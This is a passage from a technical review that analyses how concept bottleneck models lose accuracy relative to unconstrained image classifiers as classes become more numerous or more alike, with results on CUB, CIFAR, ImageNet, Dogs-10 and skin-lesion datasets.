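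Average accuracy therefore depends on the share of classes that have near neighbours, which need not rise with the number of classes. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 classes contains 100 pairs that differ in one attribute, and every other class is far from the rest. A 10 percent confusion rate within those pairs affects one-fifth of the classes, so average accuracy falls by about 2 points. A ten-class dataset with four such pairs loses about 8 points. If new classes come from the same domain, however, the number of classes and the fineness of the distinctions are linked, because adding a sparrow species can reduce an existing species' distance to its nearest neighbour but cannot increase it.

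This view of classification predates CBMs. In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Dietterich and Bakiri (1995) gave each class a pattern of yes-or-no answers, trained one classifier per answer and chose the class whose pattern was closest to the predictions. If every pair of patterns differs in at least seven places, the method can correct any three errors. They warned that patterns built from meaningful attributes tend to be poorly separated, partly because designers often add an attribute just to tell two classes apart. Two classes in their example differed in only one attribute. CBM concept lists can have the same problem, since a language model asked to describe each class separately may give two similar species nearly the same description.

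Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, worked out how class count and separation combine. They measured excess error, meaning errors beyond those of the best possible classifier, so it amounts to an accuracy gap with an ideal baseline. Under certain conditions, when the answers have independent Gaussian noise, the excess error is at most

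(C − 1) × e^(−κd),

where d is the number of answers that separate the correct class from its nearest rival, and κ is larger when the answers are less noisy. To keep this bound the same with 1,000 classes as with 10, d has to rise by only 4.7/κ. Conversely, if the two most probable classes differ in only a few answers, some excess error always remains, no matter how many other answers the model uses.

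Having more attributes that separate classes helps less if the model tends to misjudge those attributes together. If deep shade makes all five colour judgements wrong at once, five attributes are no better than one. Kumoi and colleagues proved that errors shared across answers can limit how much extra separation can help. In their tests on CIFAR-100 images, a set of answers with 2.5 to 4.5 times the separation had an error rate 0.2 points higher.

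Concept scores for birds could realistically share errors. Saralajew and colleagues built a CBM that scores each concept from a small patch of the image, but training on species-wide labels led it to score body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. A branch in front of the head could then distort many scores that are supposed to be separate evidence.

### The baseline gets worse too

All these difficulties also affect the unconstrained baseline. Its features carry limited information about the class, similar classes lie close together in its feature space, and a blurred photograph hides the same markings from both models. The gap equals the share of images that only the baseline gets right minus the share that only the CBM gets right. Images that both models get wrong lower both accuracies but do not affect the gap.

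The attribute example can produce a growing accuracy gap or no gap. Suppose the backbone's features contain several independent cues for telling two species apart, each wrong 10 percent of the time, and the named concepts cover some of these cues.

| Cues in the features | Cues covered by concepts | Baseline error | CBM error | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 2.8% | 1.9 points |
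| 3 | 1 | 2.8% | 10% | 7.2 points |
| 3 | 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% | none |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% | none |

The distinction in the second row is subtler than the one in the first, and the gap is almost four times as large. The distinction in the last row is subtler still, but there is no gap because the concepts cover the only available cue. There is also no gap when the features contain no cue for telling two classes apart, because both models have to guess.

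Fano's inequality leads to a similar conclusion about class count. If the concept scores carry one bit less information about the class than the features do, the simple bounds on the two models' error rates differ by 1/log₂ C, provided that both bounds are above zero. The difference is 13 percentage points for 200 classes and 10 for 1,000. The actual gap can be larger or smaller, since the bounds are only minimum error rates. But a fixed loss of information doesn't create a gap that grows with class count, and the bounds move further apart only if the loss grows faster than log₂ C.

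Kumoi and colleagues found that the gap widened or disappeared depending on which yes-or-no questions they used to identify the classes. They took ResNet-50 features for 16, 128 and 256 ImageNet classes, reduced them to 128 dimensions and trained an ordinary linear classifier as a baseline. In their short code, each class had a binary serial number and a separate classifier predicted each digit, so some classes differed in just one answer. Their long code had a classifier for every pair of classes, trained to separate that pair from all the other classes.

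| Classes | Baseline error | Short code error | Long code error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.7% | 12.6% | 3.7% |
| 128 | 12.1% | 68.2% | 10.2% |
| 256 | 15.6% | 87.1% | 12.8% |

The short code's gap to the baseline grows from 9 to 72 points, while the long code matches the baseline on 16 classes and beats it on 128 and 256. Poor separation is probably not the only reason the short code fails. Its questions split the classes into arbitrary halves, and Papageorgiou and colleagues showed that a flat boundary can reliably split randomly placed class centres this way only if there are at least about half as many dimensions as classes. With 256 classes and 128 dimensions, the questions may have become too hard. The long code also needs 32,640 classifiers for 256 classes, while the short code needs eight. Neither set of answers is readable as an explanation, but the experiment shows that the gap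 can stay small as classes are added if the intermediate answers separate the classes well.

A CBM's accuracy gap grows with the number of classes only if the added classes increasingly depend on distinctions that the features preserve but the concept scores lose. This could happen if similar classes are added without expanding the concept list, or if the new classes differ in details that the list omits. Finer distinctions would widen the gap for the same reason if the concept scores lost useful cues faster than the features did.

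Even then, the remaining concepts may make up for the missing ones. *Concept frustration* (2026) derives the best accuracy that known concepts allow in a simplified statistical model. Accuracy falls when the known concepts can't recover relevant information, but correlations can let them recover some of what is missing. For example, leaving beak curvature off the list doesn't lower accuracy if the listed colours already predict it for every species in the dataset.

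## What happens when only the number of classes changes?

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in much more than their number of classes, so a better test would add classes to a single dataset and change nothing else. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) came close to this in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*. They trained a model called BotCL on the first n classes of CUB and of ImageNet, always with 50 concepts, and compared it with an ordinary network as n grew.

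### Fifty concepts for more and more classes

BotCL learns its concepts during training. Each concept is a vector that the model compares with every region of the image. The matches for each concept add up to a score between 0 and 1, and one linear layer predicts the class from the 50 scores. The concepts have no names, so a person has to look at the regions that activate a concept and decide what it stands for.

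With a ResNet-18 backbone and all 200 classes of CUB, BotCL reached 74.0 percent accuracy and the baseline 73.1. On the first 200 classes of ImageNet, the figures were 79.5 and 78.6. Leads of 0.9 points could easily be noise on test sets of 5,794 and 10,000 images, so they are best read as ties. Wang and colleagues also tested the larger ResNet-101. They concluded that BotCL loses hardly any accuracy on small and medium-sized datasets, but loses more above 200 classes.

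*Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) tests BotCL on more than 200 ImageNet classes, where its accuracy drops, and suggests that more concepts might reduce the drop. A second experiment supports this. With 50 classes, accuracy was highest with 150 concepts on CUB and 100 on ImageNet, or two to three concepts per class. The main experiment has only one concept for every four classes at 200 classes. BotCL can't maintain two concepts per class beyond about 150 classes, because training fails with 300 concepts or more. The drop therefore shows what happens when classes are added to a fixed set of concepts, but not whether more classes would lower accuracy on their own.

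BotCL's training objective also makes it harder to handle many classes. Its contrastive loss rescales the concept scores to between −1 and 1, multiplies two images' scores concept by concept and adds up the products. Training pushes this total up for images of the same class and down for images of different classes. With 50 concepts, at most 51 score patterns can have a negative total for every pair, and at most 100 can have no positive totals. So with more than 100 classes, 50 concepts cannot fully satisfy the loss. BotCL still matched the baseline at 200 classes, so this is not a hard limit on accuracy, but the conflict grows with each added class.

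In another respect, the experiment favors BotCL, because the contrastive loss uses the class labels and so lets the concepts become whatever separates the classes. When Wang and colleagues trained the concepts to reconstruct the image instead, accuracy at 200 classes fell to 69.3 percent on CUB and 72.0 percent on ImageNet, leaving gaps of 3.8 and 6.6 points instead of ties. A CBM with named concepts has less freedom to fit the classes, and there is no reason to expect it to keep up until exactly 200 classes.

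The order of the classes matters too. In ImageNet's standard numbering, the first 151 classes are fish, birds, reptiles and other animals, and the next 118 are dog breeds, so going from 200 to 269 classes adds only dog breeds. The drop begins where the new classes are most alike. Choosing the classes at random for each n would have avoided this confound.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Among the standard benchmarks, the two CIFAR datasets come closest to a controlled pair. Each has 50,000 small training images, and Label-free CBM and *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) both used CLIP's ResNet-50 as the backbone for the two datasets.

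Post-hoc CBM learns each concept from 50 pairs of images, one showing the concept and one not. A linear classifier separates the two groups in the backbone's feature space, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary represents the concept. An image's score for the concept is how far its features extend in that direction. A second version, which needs no labelled images, looks up concepts for each class in ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, and uses CLIP's vector for each concept's name as its direction.

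Oikarinen and colleagues quote accuracies for Post-hoc CBM that differ from those in the final version of the Post-hoc paper, probably because they used an earlier version. Both sets appear below.

| Method | Gap, CIFAR-10 | Gap, CIFAR-100 | Error ratio, CIFAR-10 | Error ratio, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 2.4 | 5.0 | 1.21 | 1.17 |
| Post-hoc CBM, quoted figures | 18.3 | 26.9 | 2.63 | 1.90 |
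| Post-hoc CBM, final figures | 11.1 | 18.1 | 1.99 | 1.61 |
| Post-hoc CBM with CLIP concepts, quoted figures | 4.3 | 14.1 | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| Post-hoc CBM with CLIP concepts, final figures | 5.5 | 10.1 | 1.49 | 1.34 |

The accuracy gap is 2.6 to 9.8 points larger on CIFAR-100 in every row. The error ratio falls in every row but one, because the baseline's error rate rises from 11 to 30 percent.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that their concepts were too few and too general for finer classes. They used the same 170 labelled concepts for both datasets, among them "dog", "snow", "stripes" and "blurriness". With CLIP concepts, the list grew from 206 to 527, and the gap widened by 4.6 points instead of 7.0 in the final figures. Label-free CBM's list grew from 128 to 824, and its gap widened by 2.6 points. These results seem to be good evidence that a longer list offsets the extra classes only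 if the gap is measured in points. In proportion, the gap grew least with the fixed list, by a factor of 1.6, compared with 1.8 for CLIP concepts and 2.1 for Label-free CBM.

A variant, Post-hoc CBM-h, gives clearer evidence of where accuracy is lost. It keeps the trained CBM and adds a second linear classifier, which reads the backbone's features directly and corrects the CBM's class scores. With CLIP concepts, this reduced the gaps to 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100. The variant is no longer a true CBM, but its accuracy shows that most of the information the CBM lacked for a hundred classes was present in the backbone's features and missing from the concept scores.

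CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ in more than the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class, but this probably doesn't explain why Post-hoc CBM's accuracy gap is wider there. For a hundred classes, a linear probe on 1,024 features has to fit about 102,000 weights, while a final layer on 170 concepts has to fit only 17,000. Having fewer images should therefore hurt the probe more, which would narrow the gap. CIFAR-100 also includes classes, such as maples and oaks, that are more alike than any in CIFAR-10. The gap could have widened because of these finer distinctions or because of the ninety additional classes.

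### The same images with fewer labels

Merging classes into broader categories changes the number of classes without changing the images. Xie and colleagues did this for their two-level CBM, and also gave the sparse baseline a classifier for each level. The table shows the CBM's lead over that baseline, in points.

| Dataset | Original classes | CBM's lead | Broad categories | CBM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
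| CIFAR-100 | 100 | +10.9 | 20 | +1.2 |
| CUB | 200 | −0.6 | 70 | −0.7 |
| Places365 | 365 | +7.2 | 9 | −4.8 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | +1.2 | 61 | −1.0 |

On all four datasets, the CBM does worse relative to its baseline on the broad categories than on the narrower ones, though on CUB the difference is negligible. This is the opposite of what we would expect if additional classes hurt CBMs more than their baselines.

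The sparse baseline partly explains this. Sparsity lowers that baseline's accuracy about twice as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, so a CBM measured against it can look better as classes are added, even as its gap to the ordinary baseline grows. Xie and colleagues had no ordinary baseline for the broad categories, so their results don't show how the usual accuracy gap would change.

The concept lists differ as well. The CBM's position worsened most on Places365, where the list shrank from 2,202 concepts for the scenes to 99 for the nine categories. Its position hardly changed on CUB, where the list grew from 211 concepts to 559.

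Broad categories are also not necessarily easier for a linear layer to predict. When Xie and colleagues' model chose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, its choice fell in the right category 87.8 percent of the time. The part of the model trained to choose among the 61 categories directly was right only 81.5 percent of the time. A category such as "dog" covers animals that look quite different, but the final layer has only one set of weights for all of them. When the model chooses a breed first, each breed has its own weights, and mistaking one breed for another still gives the right category.

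### Classes that arrive in stages

In class-incremental learning, a model receives its classes in batches and must choose among all the classes it has seen so far, usually without access to earlier images. *CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy gap between interpretable and unrestricted models is larger in this setting than in ordinary training. The number of classes can't be the only cause, because these models also forget earlier classes as they learn new ones.

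CI-CBM extends Label-free CBM to this setting. With each batch, it adds concepts for the new classes, leaving out any that duplicate existing ones. A penalty keeps the old concept scores from drifting. Retraining the final layer also requires examples of the old classes, so the model makes substitutes by taking features from the most similar new class, subtracting that class's average and adding the old class's stored average. Javadi and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of unrestricted models and an average gain of 36 percent over earlier interpretable methods, so the wide gap in those earlier methods was mostly avoidable.

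New classes bring new concepts, and these often describe the old classes too. If "webbed feet" is added only with the goose class, the duck images that could have helped the model learn the concept have already been discarded. *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is. Across three datasets, an average of 35.7 percent of the images that matched a later concept came from earlier classes. On CUB, CI-CBM recognised only 23.0 percent of these older matches, while a model that kept all its images recognised 48.5 percent.

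Their own method, RetroCBM, also reaches 48.5 percent without keeping images. Let z be an image's backbone features, u its vector in a vision-language model, and e the same model's vector for a concept's name. The target score for the concept is the product of e and u. Before discarding the images, RetroCBM stores two averages, S<sub>zz</sub> of the products zzᵀ and S<sub>zu</sub> of the products zuᵀ, with equal weight for each class. When a new concept arrives, its weights in the concept layer are

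w = (S<sub>zz</sub> + λI)⁻¹ S<sub>zu</sub> e,

where λ limits the size of the weights and I is the identity matrix. These are exactly the weights that ridge regression, a standard method for fitting linear models, would find from all the images seen so far. The same stored averages let the final layer work out how much the new concept should count for each old class.

Across six datasets, RetroCBM's average accuracy over the stages was 18.1 percent higher, in relative terms, than CI-CBM's. Some of the loss that seems to come from adding classes therefore comes from failing to use new concepts for old classes. RetroCBM's concept layer matches one trained on all the images at once, so comparing RetroCBM with a linear probe after each stage would show how the gap changes with the number of classes, with little interference from forgetting.

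### Splitting one large choice into smaller ones

If the number of options is itself a problem, a model might do better by narrowing them down in steps. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges the classes in a tree. Wang and Paschke average the CLIP features of each class, repeatedly merge the closest groups, and prune the result to four branching points, or five for ImageNet. Each branching point gets its own share of the concepts, chosen to tell its branches apart. To recognise a cat in CIFAR-10, the model first separates animals from vehicles, then narrows the animals to domesticated ones, and then chooses the cat.

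At each branching point, the model weighs the local concept scores to give every branch a probability. A class's score is the product of the probabilities along its path, adjusted by a learned factor for that class. For a photograph of a painted bunting, the three steps had probabilities of 100, 98.99 and 99.97 percent, which multiply to 98.96 percent. Uncertainty compounds across steps, so three steps at 95 percent would give only 86 percent.

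Wang and Paschke compared this model with a linear probe and with LaBo, a flat CBM that also selects its concepts from a language model's suggestions. All three used CLIP's ViT-B/32 backbone, and the two concept models had the same number of concepts.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Linear probe | LaBo's gap | Concept Flow Model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 60 | 94.6% | 3.7 | 3.0 |
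| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 200 | 77.5% | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| UCF101 | 101 | 202 | 95.0% | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| CUB | 200 | 400 | 71.7% | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 400 | 75.3% | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 73.0% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The tree closes at most a fifth of LaBo's gap, and none of it on UCF101, a dataset of video frames showing human actions. ImageNet has almost no gap to close. The 1,000 concepts used there outnumber the backbone's 512 features, and a flat CBM with randomly chosen phrases as concepts is about as accurate.

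CIFAR-10 and UCF101 are useful to compare because their probes are almost equally accurate, so all three measures of loss have to agree. LaBo's gap is nearly three times as large on UCF101, which has 101 classes, as on CIFAR-10, which has 10. But UCF101 also has fewer training images per class (about 76, compared with 4,000 for CIFAR-10 in this experiment), and its classes are actions instead of objects.

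The tree still leaves many options at each choice. With 200 classes and four branching points, there are 203 branches, or about 51 per choice. Deeper trees split the classes further, but Wang and Paschke found that they were less accurate when the total number of concepts stayed the same, because each branching point had fewer concepts. The drop was large with 60 random phrases on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 88.4 percent with one branching point to 54.1 percent with nine.

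Another version of the model, whose branching points use CLIP's features directly instead of concepts, came within 0.1 points of the linear probe on CIFAR-10, 0.3 on CUB and 0.8 on UCF101. Choosing in steps therefore lowers accuracy very little, and nearly all of the gap comes from the concepts. The grouping does have to be sensible, since random groups lowered the full model's accuracy by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 5.3 on CUB and 10.9 on TinyImageNet.

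The tree's main advantage is that it needs fewer concepts per class. On CIFAR-10 it used an average of 7, while LaBo used 58. When Wang and Paschke limited the tree and a flat model, a version of Post-hoc CBM, to five concepts per class on CIFAR-10, the tree was 90.7 percent accurate and the flat model 85.9 percent.

The two-level CBM of Xie and colleagues still chooses among all the classes at once. It uses the hierarchy only in training, which encourages consistent predictions from the two levels, based on the same parts of the image. Compared with training the levels separately, this raised accuracy on the original classes by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100, 1.5 on CUB, 2.2 on Places365 and 3.5 on ImageNet. The gains increase with the number of classes, although four datasets would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. Little of the improvement can come from the extra concepts, because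 when Xie and colleagues gave the flat Label-free CBM as many concepts as both levels combined, its accuracy rose by only 0.08 points on CUB and 0.14 on ImageNet.

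## What happens when only the subtlety of the distinctions changes?

Merging classes into broader groups, as Xie and colleagues did, makes the distinctions coarser but also reduces the number of classes, so it can't separate the two effects. A better test compares two datasets with the same number of classes, one of unrelated things and the other of close relatives. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on such a pair. Imagenette has ten ImageNet classes with little in common, such as chain saws and golf balls. Dogs-10 has ten dog breeds, including three retrievers and two similar-looking sled dogs, the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog.

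### How AnyBottle chooses its concepts

AnyBottle builds a CBM with only as many concepts as the task seems to need. It starts with a frozen CLIP variant as the backbone and a pool of 8,192 candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder. DN-CBM also gets its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, but AnyBottle's works on small patches of the image, and a concept's score is its highest value in any patch. The unconstrained baseline, called the teacher, is a two-layer network trained on the same backbone's features.

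The method adds one concept per round, in three steps:

1. It predicts the teacher's class scores from the concepts chosen so far, using least squares, and picks out the 200 images where this prediction is worst.
2. In those images, it looks for patches that influence the teacher but not the current CBM, and shortlists up to 30 concepts that are active there.
3. It adds the concept that best accounts for the remaining errors and retrains the final layer.

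For the third step, let R be the table of remaining errors, with a row for each image and a column for each class, and let c<sub>j</sub> be the list of concept j's scores. AnyBottle adds the concept with the largest value of ‖c<sub>j</sub>ᵀR‖ / ‖c<sub>j</sub>‖. This value is high when the concept's scores are high on images with similar errors, and the division prevents a concept from being chosen just because its scores are large. On Imagenette, the eleventh round added a concept for toothed chains, which helped with chain saws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

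Selection can stop once the CBM's accuracy on validation images is within 0.1 points of the teacher's. It also stops if no useful candidate remains, if progress stalls for 10 or 20 rounds, or if it reaches a limit of 300 or 500 rounds. AnyBottle then keeps the set of concepts with the best validation accuracy and retrains the final layer.

### Ten objects and ten breeds

The table covers all six image datasets that Stammer and colleagues used. A negative gap means the CBM was more accurate than the teacher. Accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs. The last two columns are for a version in which every concept is either on or off.

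| Dataset | Accuracy gap | Concepts | Gap, on-or-off | Concepts, on-or-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | −0.3 ± 0.6 | 34 | −0.1 ± 0.4 | 90 |
| Dogs-10 | 1.8 ± 0.3 | 37 | −0.3 ± 0.8 | 89 |
| Machines-15 | −0.3 ± 0.4 | 110 | 0.9 ± 1.1 | 141 |
| Mixed-20 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 76 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 79 |
| Flowers-102 | −1.1 ± 0.4 | 166 | −0.7 ± 0.2 | 335 |
| ISIC-7 | 2.2 ± 0.2 | 447 | 4.6 ± 2.1 | 465 |

With graded scores, the CBM is 0.3 points above the teacher on Imagenette and 1.8 points below it on Dogs-10, using almost the same number of concepts. The Imagenette lead is smaller than its own spread, so it is best read as a tie. The loss on Dogs-10 is six times its spread, and the 2.1-point difference between the datasets is about three times their combined spread. On these figures, finer distinctions lower the CBM's accuracy relative to the teacher's by about two points.

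That loss of accuracy disappears when each concept score is reduced to "present" or "absent". The CBM beats the teacher by 0.3 points on Dogs-10 and by 0.1 on Imagenette, and the difference between these margins is well within the spread. This is unexpected, because discarding the degree of each concept ought to do more harm when classes differ only by degree, as a husky and an Eskimo dog might in their ears.

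There is some reason to believe the graded result. Stammer and colleagues removed parts of the selection procedure one by one until they were choosing concepts at random. The gap stayed between 1.4 and 2.3 points on Dogs-10 throughout, and between −0.4 and 0.9 on Imagenette. Random selection also ended with 129 concepts for the dogs, so the on-or-off version probably didn't do better just because it had more concepts.

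But all these runs used the same test images, and the Dogs-10 test set has only 500, so a gap of 1.8 points amounts to nine images. If exactly one of the two models were right on 6 percent of the images, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.1 points. That is much more than the reported spread, which only reflects differences between training runs. On the other five datasets, the on-or-off version did slightly or clearly worse than the graded one, which suggests that luck affected at least one of the two Dogs-10 results.

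The validation results suggest this too. When selection ended on Dogs-10, the graded CBM was 0.05 points ahead of the teacher on the 700 validation images, which is a third of one image. On the test images, it was 1.8 points behind. AnyBottle checks the same validation images after every round, so a set of concepts can match the teacher's accuracy partly by chance, and selection may then stop too early.

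An older experiment did find that on-or-off answers reduced accuracy more on harder datasets. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (2023) describes a classifier that relies on the answers to a limited number of questions about each image. Restricting those answers to on or off lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10, 4.8 on Stanford Cars and just over 7 on CUB. It also lost just over 7 points on CIFAR-100, where most classes are less alike than bird species, so fineness can't fully explain the losses. The number of questions was fixed for each dataset, whereas AnyBottle could compensate for cruder scores by adding concepts, as it did on Dogs-10, where it went from 37 to 89.

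### Where the difficulty goes

The other four datasets differ in both the number of classes and how alike the classes are. Machines-15 includes some similar vehicles, such as sports cars and convertibles, but also submarines and forklifts. Mixed-20 combines ten distinct animals with ten distinct machines. Flowers-102 is the fine-grained benchmark described earlier, and ISIC-7 contains close-up photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion.

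Across all six datasets, the graded gaps lie between −1.1 and 2.2 points, while the number of concepts varies thirteenfold. This is largely because selection normally stops once the CBM matches the teacher on the validation images. Harder datasets usually take more rounds to reach that point, so difficulty mainly lengthens the list of concepts. It widens the gap when selection ends for some other reason. On ISIC-7, the CBM stopped improving after more than 300 rounds, when it was still 3.1 points behind the teacher on the validation images.

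AnyBottle needed 447 concepts for seven kinds of lesion but only 166 for 102 kinds of flower, which is about 64 concepts per class for the lesions and fewer than two for the flowers. It also needed more concepts for Machines-15 than for Mixed-20, which has five more classes. The number of classes therefore doesn't determine how many concepts AnyBottle needs. Similarity between classes is a plausible reason for the longer lists.

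It can't be the only reason, because Dogs-10 needed just three more concepts than Imagenette. The backbone and the source of the concepts also matter. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) took their concepts from networks that had already learned the task. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's features, discarded the units that hardly affected the network's predictions, and had GPT-4.1 name the rest. The lesion dataset then had the shorter list, with 73 concepts for the same seven kinds of lesion, compared with 278 for the 200 bird species in CUB.

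The CBM's lead on Flowers-102 is also not evidence that fine distinctions suit concepts. As with CIFAR-100, having few training images per class should hurt the baseline teacher more, since it has roughly 314,000 weights to fit and the CBM's final layer has only about 17,000. The teacher also receives a single summary of each image, while the concepts can respond to individual patches.

### Subtle classes and ill-fitting vocabularies

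The gap on ISIC-7 may arise partly because the CBM's vocabulary doesn't fit the task, and not only because skin lesions are hard to tell apart. The autoencoder first learned its concepts from a general collection of about 12 million captioned web images, which is a poor source of vocabulary for dermatology.

Stammer and colleagues therefore adapted the pool to each dataset before selecting concepts. They passed the image features through the autoencoder, gave the rebuilt features to a classifier, and trained the autoencoder so that the classifier's predictions changed as little as possible. They also ran the selection without adapting the pool.

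| Dataset | Gap before adaptation | Gap after | Concepts before | Concepts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.1 | −0.3 | 81 | 34 |
| Dogs-10 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 36 | 37 |
| Machines-15 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 182 | 110 |
| Mixed-20 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 58 | 76 |
| Flowers-102 | 1.9 | −1.1 | 404 | 166 |
| ISIC-7 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 358 | 447 |

On ISIC-7, adaptation removed 10.2 points of the 12.4-point accuracy gap. The lesions were just as subtle as before, so most of the original gap came from the vocabulary. Some of the improvement could be leakage, since the adapted concepts are learned from a classifier that can already distinguish the classes. The remaining 2.2 points could come from the subtlety of the lesions, a vocabulary that still fits imperfectly, or the small and unbalanced validation set. On Dogs-10, adaptation made no clear difference. Web images include many dogs, so the general pool probably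 already had suitable concepts.

De Santis and colleagues also found that the choice of concepts mattered for lesions. Their unconstrained network had a balanced accuracy of 75.4 percent. Averaged over several limits on explanation length, a CBM with concepts from that network reached 71.5 percent, and Label-free CBM reached 67.3 percent on the same backbone. The language model that supplied Label-free CBM's concepts had suggested some that no photograph can show, such as "warm to the touch". But Label-free CBM also had only 35 concepts. Another CBM reached 70.8 percent with 80 concepts that a language model suggested and an object detector marked in the images.

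DN-CBM, with its general-purpose concepts, reached only about 53 percent, 22 points below the unconstrained network. Most of that difference probably came from the backbone and the limits on explanation length. DN-CBM ran on CLIP, while the unconstrained network had been trained on lesions. When Stammer and colleagues compared DN-CBM with a teacher on the same backbone, its gap on ISIC-7 was smaller than AnyBottle's.

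Synthetic images can separate subtlety from vocabulary more cleanly. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) drew two types of robot that a known rule tells apart by their body parts, then gave CBMs different lists of concepts for the same images. An unconstrained network was right about 88 percent of the time. A CBM with the seven concepts in the rule reached 84.5 percent. With twelve concepts that annotators might have listed after seeing the training images, it reached 77.6 percent, and with concepts that were chosen or labelled automatically, it reached 72 to 74 percent. The gap therefore ranged from 3.5 to 16 points, even though the number of classes and the differences between the robots stayed the same.

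The annotators' list replaced the general shape of the feet with six specific kinds of foot, and 40 percent of the test robots had a kind that wasn't on it. The robots' knees were on the list, but the concept layer did no better than chance at detecting them. Correcting the concept scores by hand fixes the errors about knees but can't make up for the missing kinds of foot. With every score corrected, the CBM with the right concepts rose to 92.0 percent accuracy, above the unconstrained network, while the CBM with the annotators' list rose only to 85.7 percent. The latter correctly classified 92 percent of the robots whose feet were on the list and 77 percent of the others.

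Skirzyński and colleagues also made concepts harder to see without changing the vocabulary. Their second task was to check completed Sudoku grids, using one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. A grid is valid only if all 27 are correct. When they reduced the resolution from 50 to 10 pixels per cell, each concept score became only a few points less accurate, but the share of grids with at least one wrong score rose from a quarter to more than half. Independent errors would have this effect if the error rate per concept rose from about 1 to 3 percent. The share of grids that the CBM could classify by itself, with a target accuracy of 99 percent, fell from 80 to 59 percent. For the unconstrained network, that share was below 5 percent at either resolution. The lower resolution hurt the CBM, but it kept a large advantage because the baseline had never learned the task well enough.

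### From ten breeds to hundreds of classes

Dogs-10 uses only ten of ImageNet's 118 dog breeds. Ten breeds form 45 pairs, of which perhaps a handful are hard to tell apart, while 118 breeds form 6,903 pairs. A concept that separates huskies from Eskimo dogs may not help separate two kinds of terrier, so the number of concepts might have to grow from 37 roughly in proportion to the number of breeds. It might grow far more slowly if many breeds share the same distinguishing features. Comparing two sets of ten classes can't show which is more likely.

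With hundreds of similar classes, AnyBottle might also need more useful concepts than it could find or add, leaving it less accurate than the teacher. It adds one concept per round after the first, for at most 500 rounds, and can only choose from patterns that the autoencoder has found. It also had about 630 training images for each dog breed, far more than CUB has for each bird species, so a rare marking would be much harder to learn from the bird photographs.

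Flowers-102 is the only one of the six datasets with many related classes, and the CBM did not fall behind there. But many of the flowers differ plainly in colour or petal shape, unlike the sparrows in CUB.

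## How large is the gap on birds, cars, aircraft and flowers?

Most published results on fine distinctions use CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. Many of them come from backbones already trained to classify these species, which makes the accuracy gap look small. On general CLIP features, a typical CBM loses 2 to 4 points on birds, 4 to 5 on aircraft, 1 to 1.5 on food and less than 1 on flowers. There is less evidence for cars. In one comparison the gap is 12 points, but the baseline may have had better features than the CBM.

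### The first results on birds

Koh and colleagues fine-tuned Inception-v3, an image network, on CUB and used a single linear layer to predict the species from 112 attribute scores.

| Model | Error rate | Gap to the standard model | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 2.4 | 1.14 |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 6.5 | 1.37 |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 6.8 | 1.39 |

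Two standard deviations across repeated runs was 0.6 to 1.2 points. The joint model's advantage is therefore real, but the difference between independent and sequential training is within the noise.

The joint model probably does better because its backbone also learns from the species labels. Koh and colleagues gave each attribute's loss a weight of 0.01, so the 112 attributes had a combined weight of 1.12, compared with 1 for the species. The joint model still predicted the attributes at least as well, with an error rate of 3.1 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for the other two models.

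The standard model is a slightly weak baseline because it is not trained on the attribute labels that the CBMs learn from. Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict both species and attributes, without using the predicted attributes to predict the species. Its error rate was 16.2 percent. Compared with that network, the gap is 3.7 points for the joint CBM and 8.1 points for the sequential one.

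### When the backbone already knows the species

Label-free CBM's gap on CUB was 2.4 points with a bird-trained backbone and 14.1 when Du and colleagues switched to CLIP's ResNet-50. In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same CLIP backbone and found a gap of 8.8 points. The size of the increase evidently depends on the settings, but both groups found a much larger gap without the bird-trained backbone.

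A simple model shows why this could happen. Suppose that the images of two species form two clusters in the feature space, and that a linear classifier splits them at the midpoint. Suppose also that the concept layer halves the distance between the clusters and leaves their spread unchanged.

| Backbone | Distance between clusters, in standard deviations | Baseline error | CBM error | Accuracy gap |
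|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the species | 8 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 2.3 points |
| General | 3 | 6.7% | 22.7% | 16.0 points |

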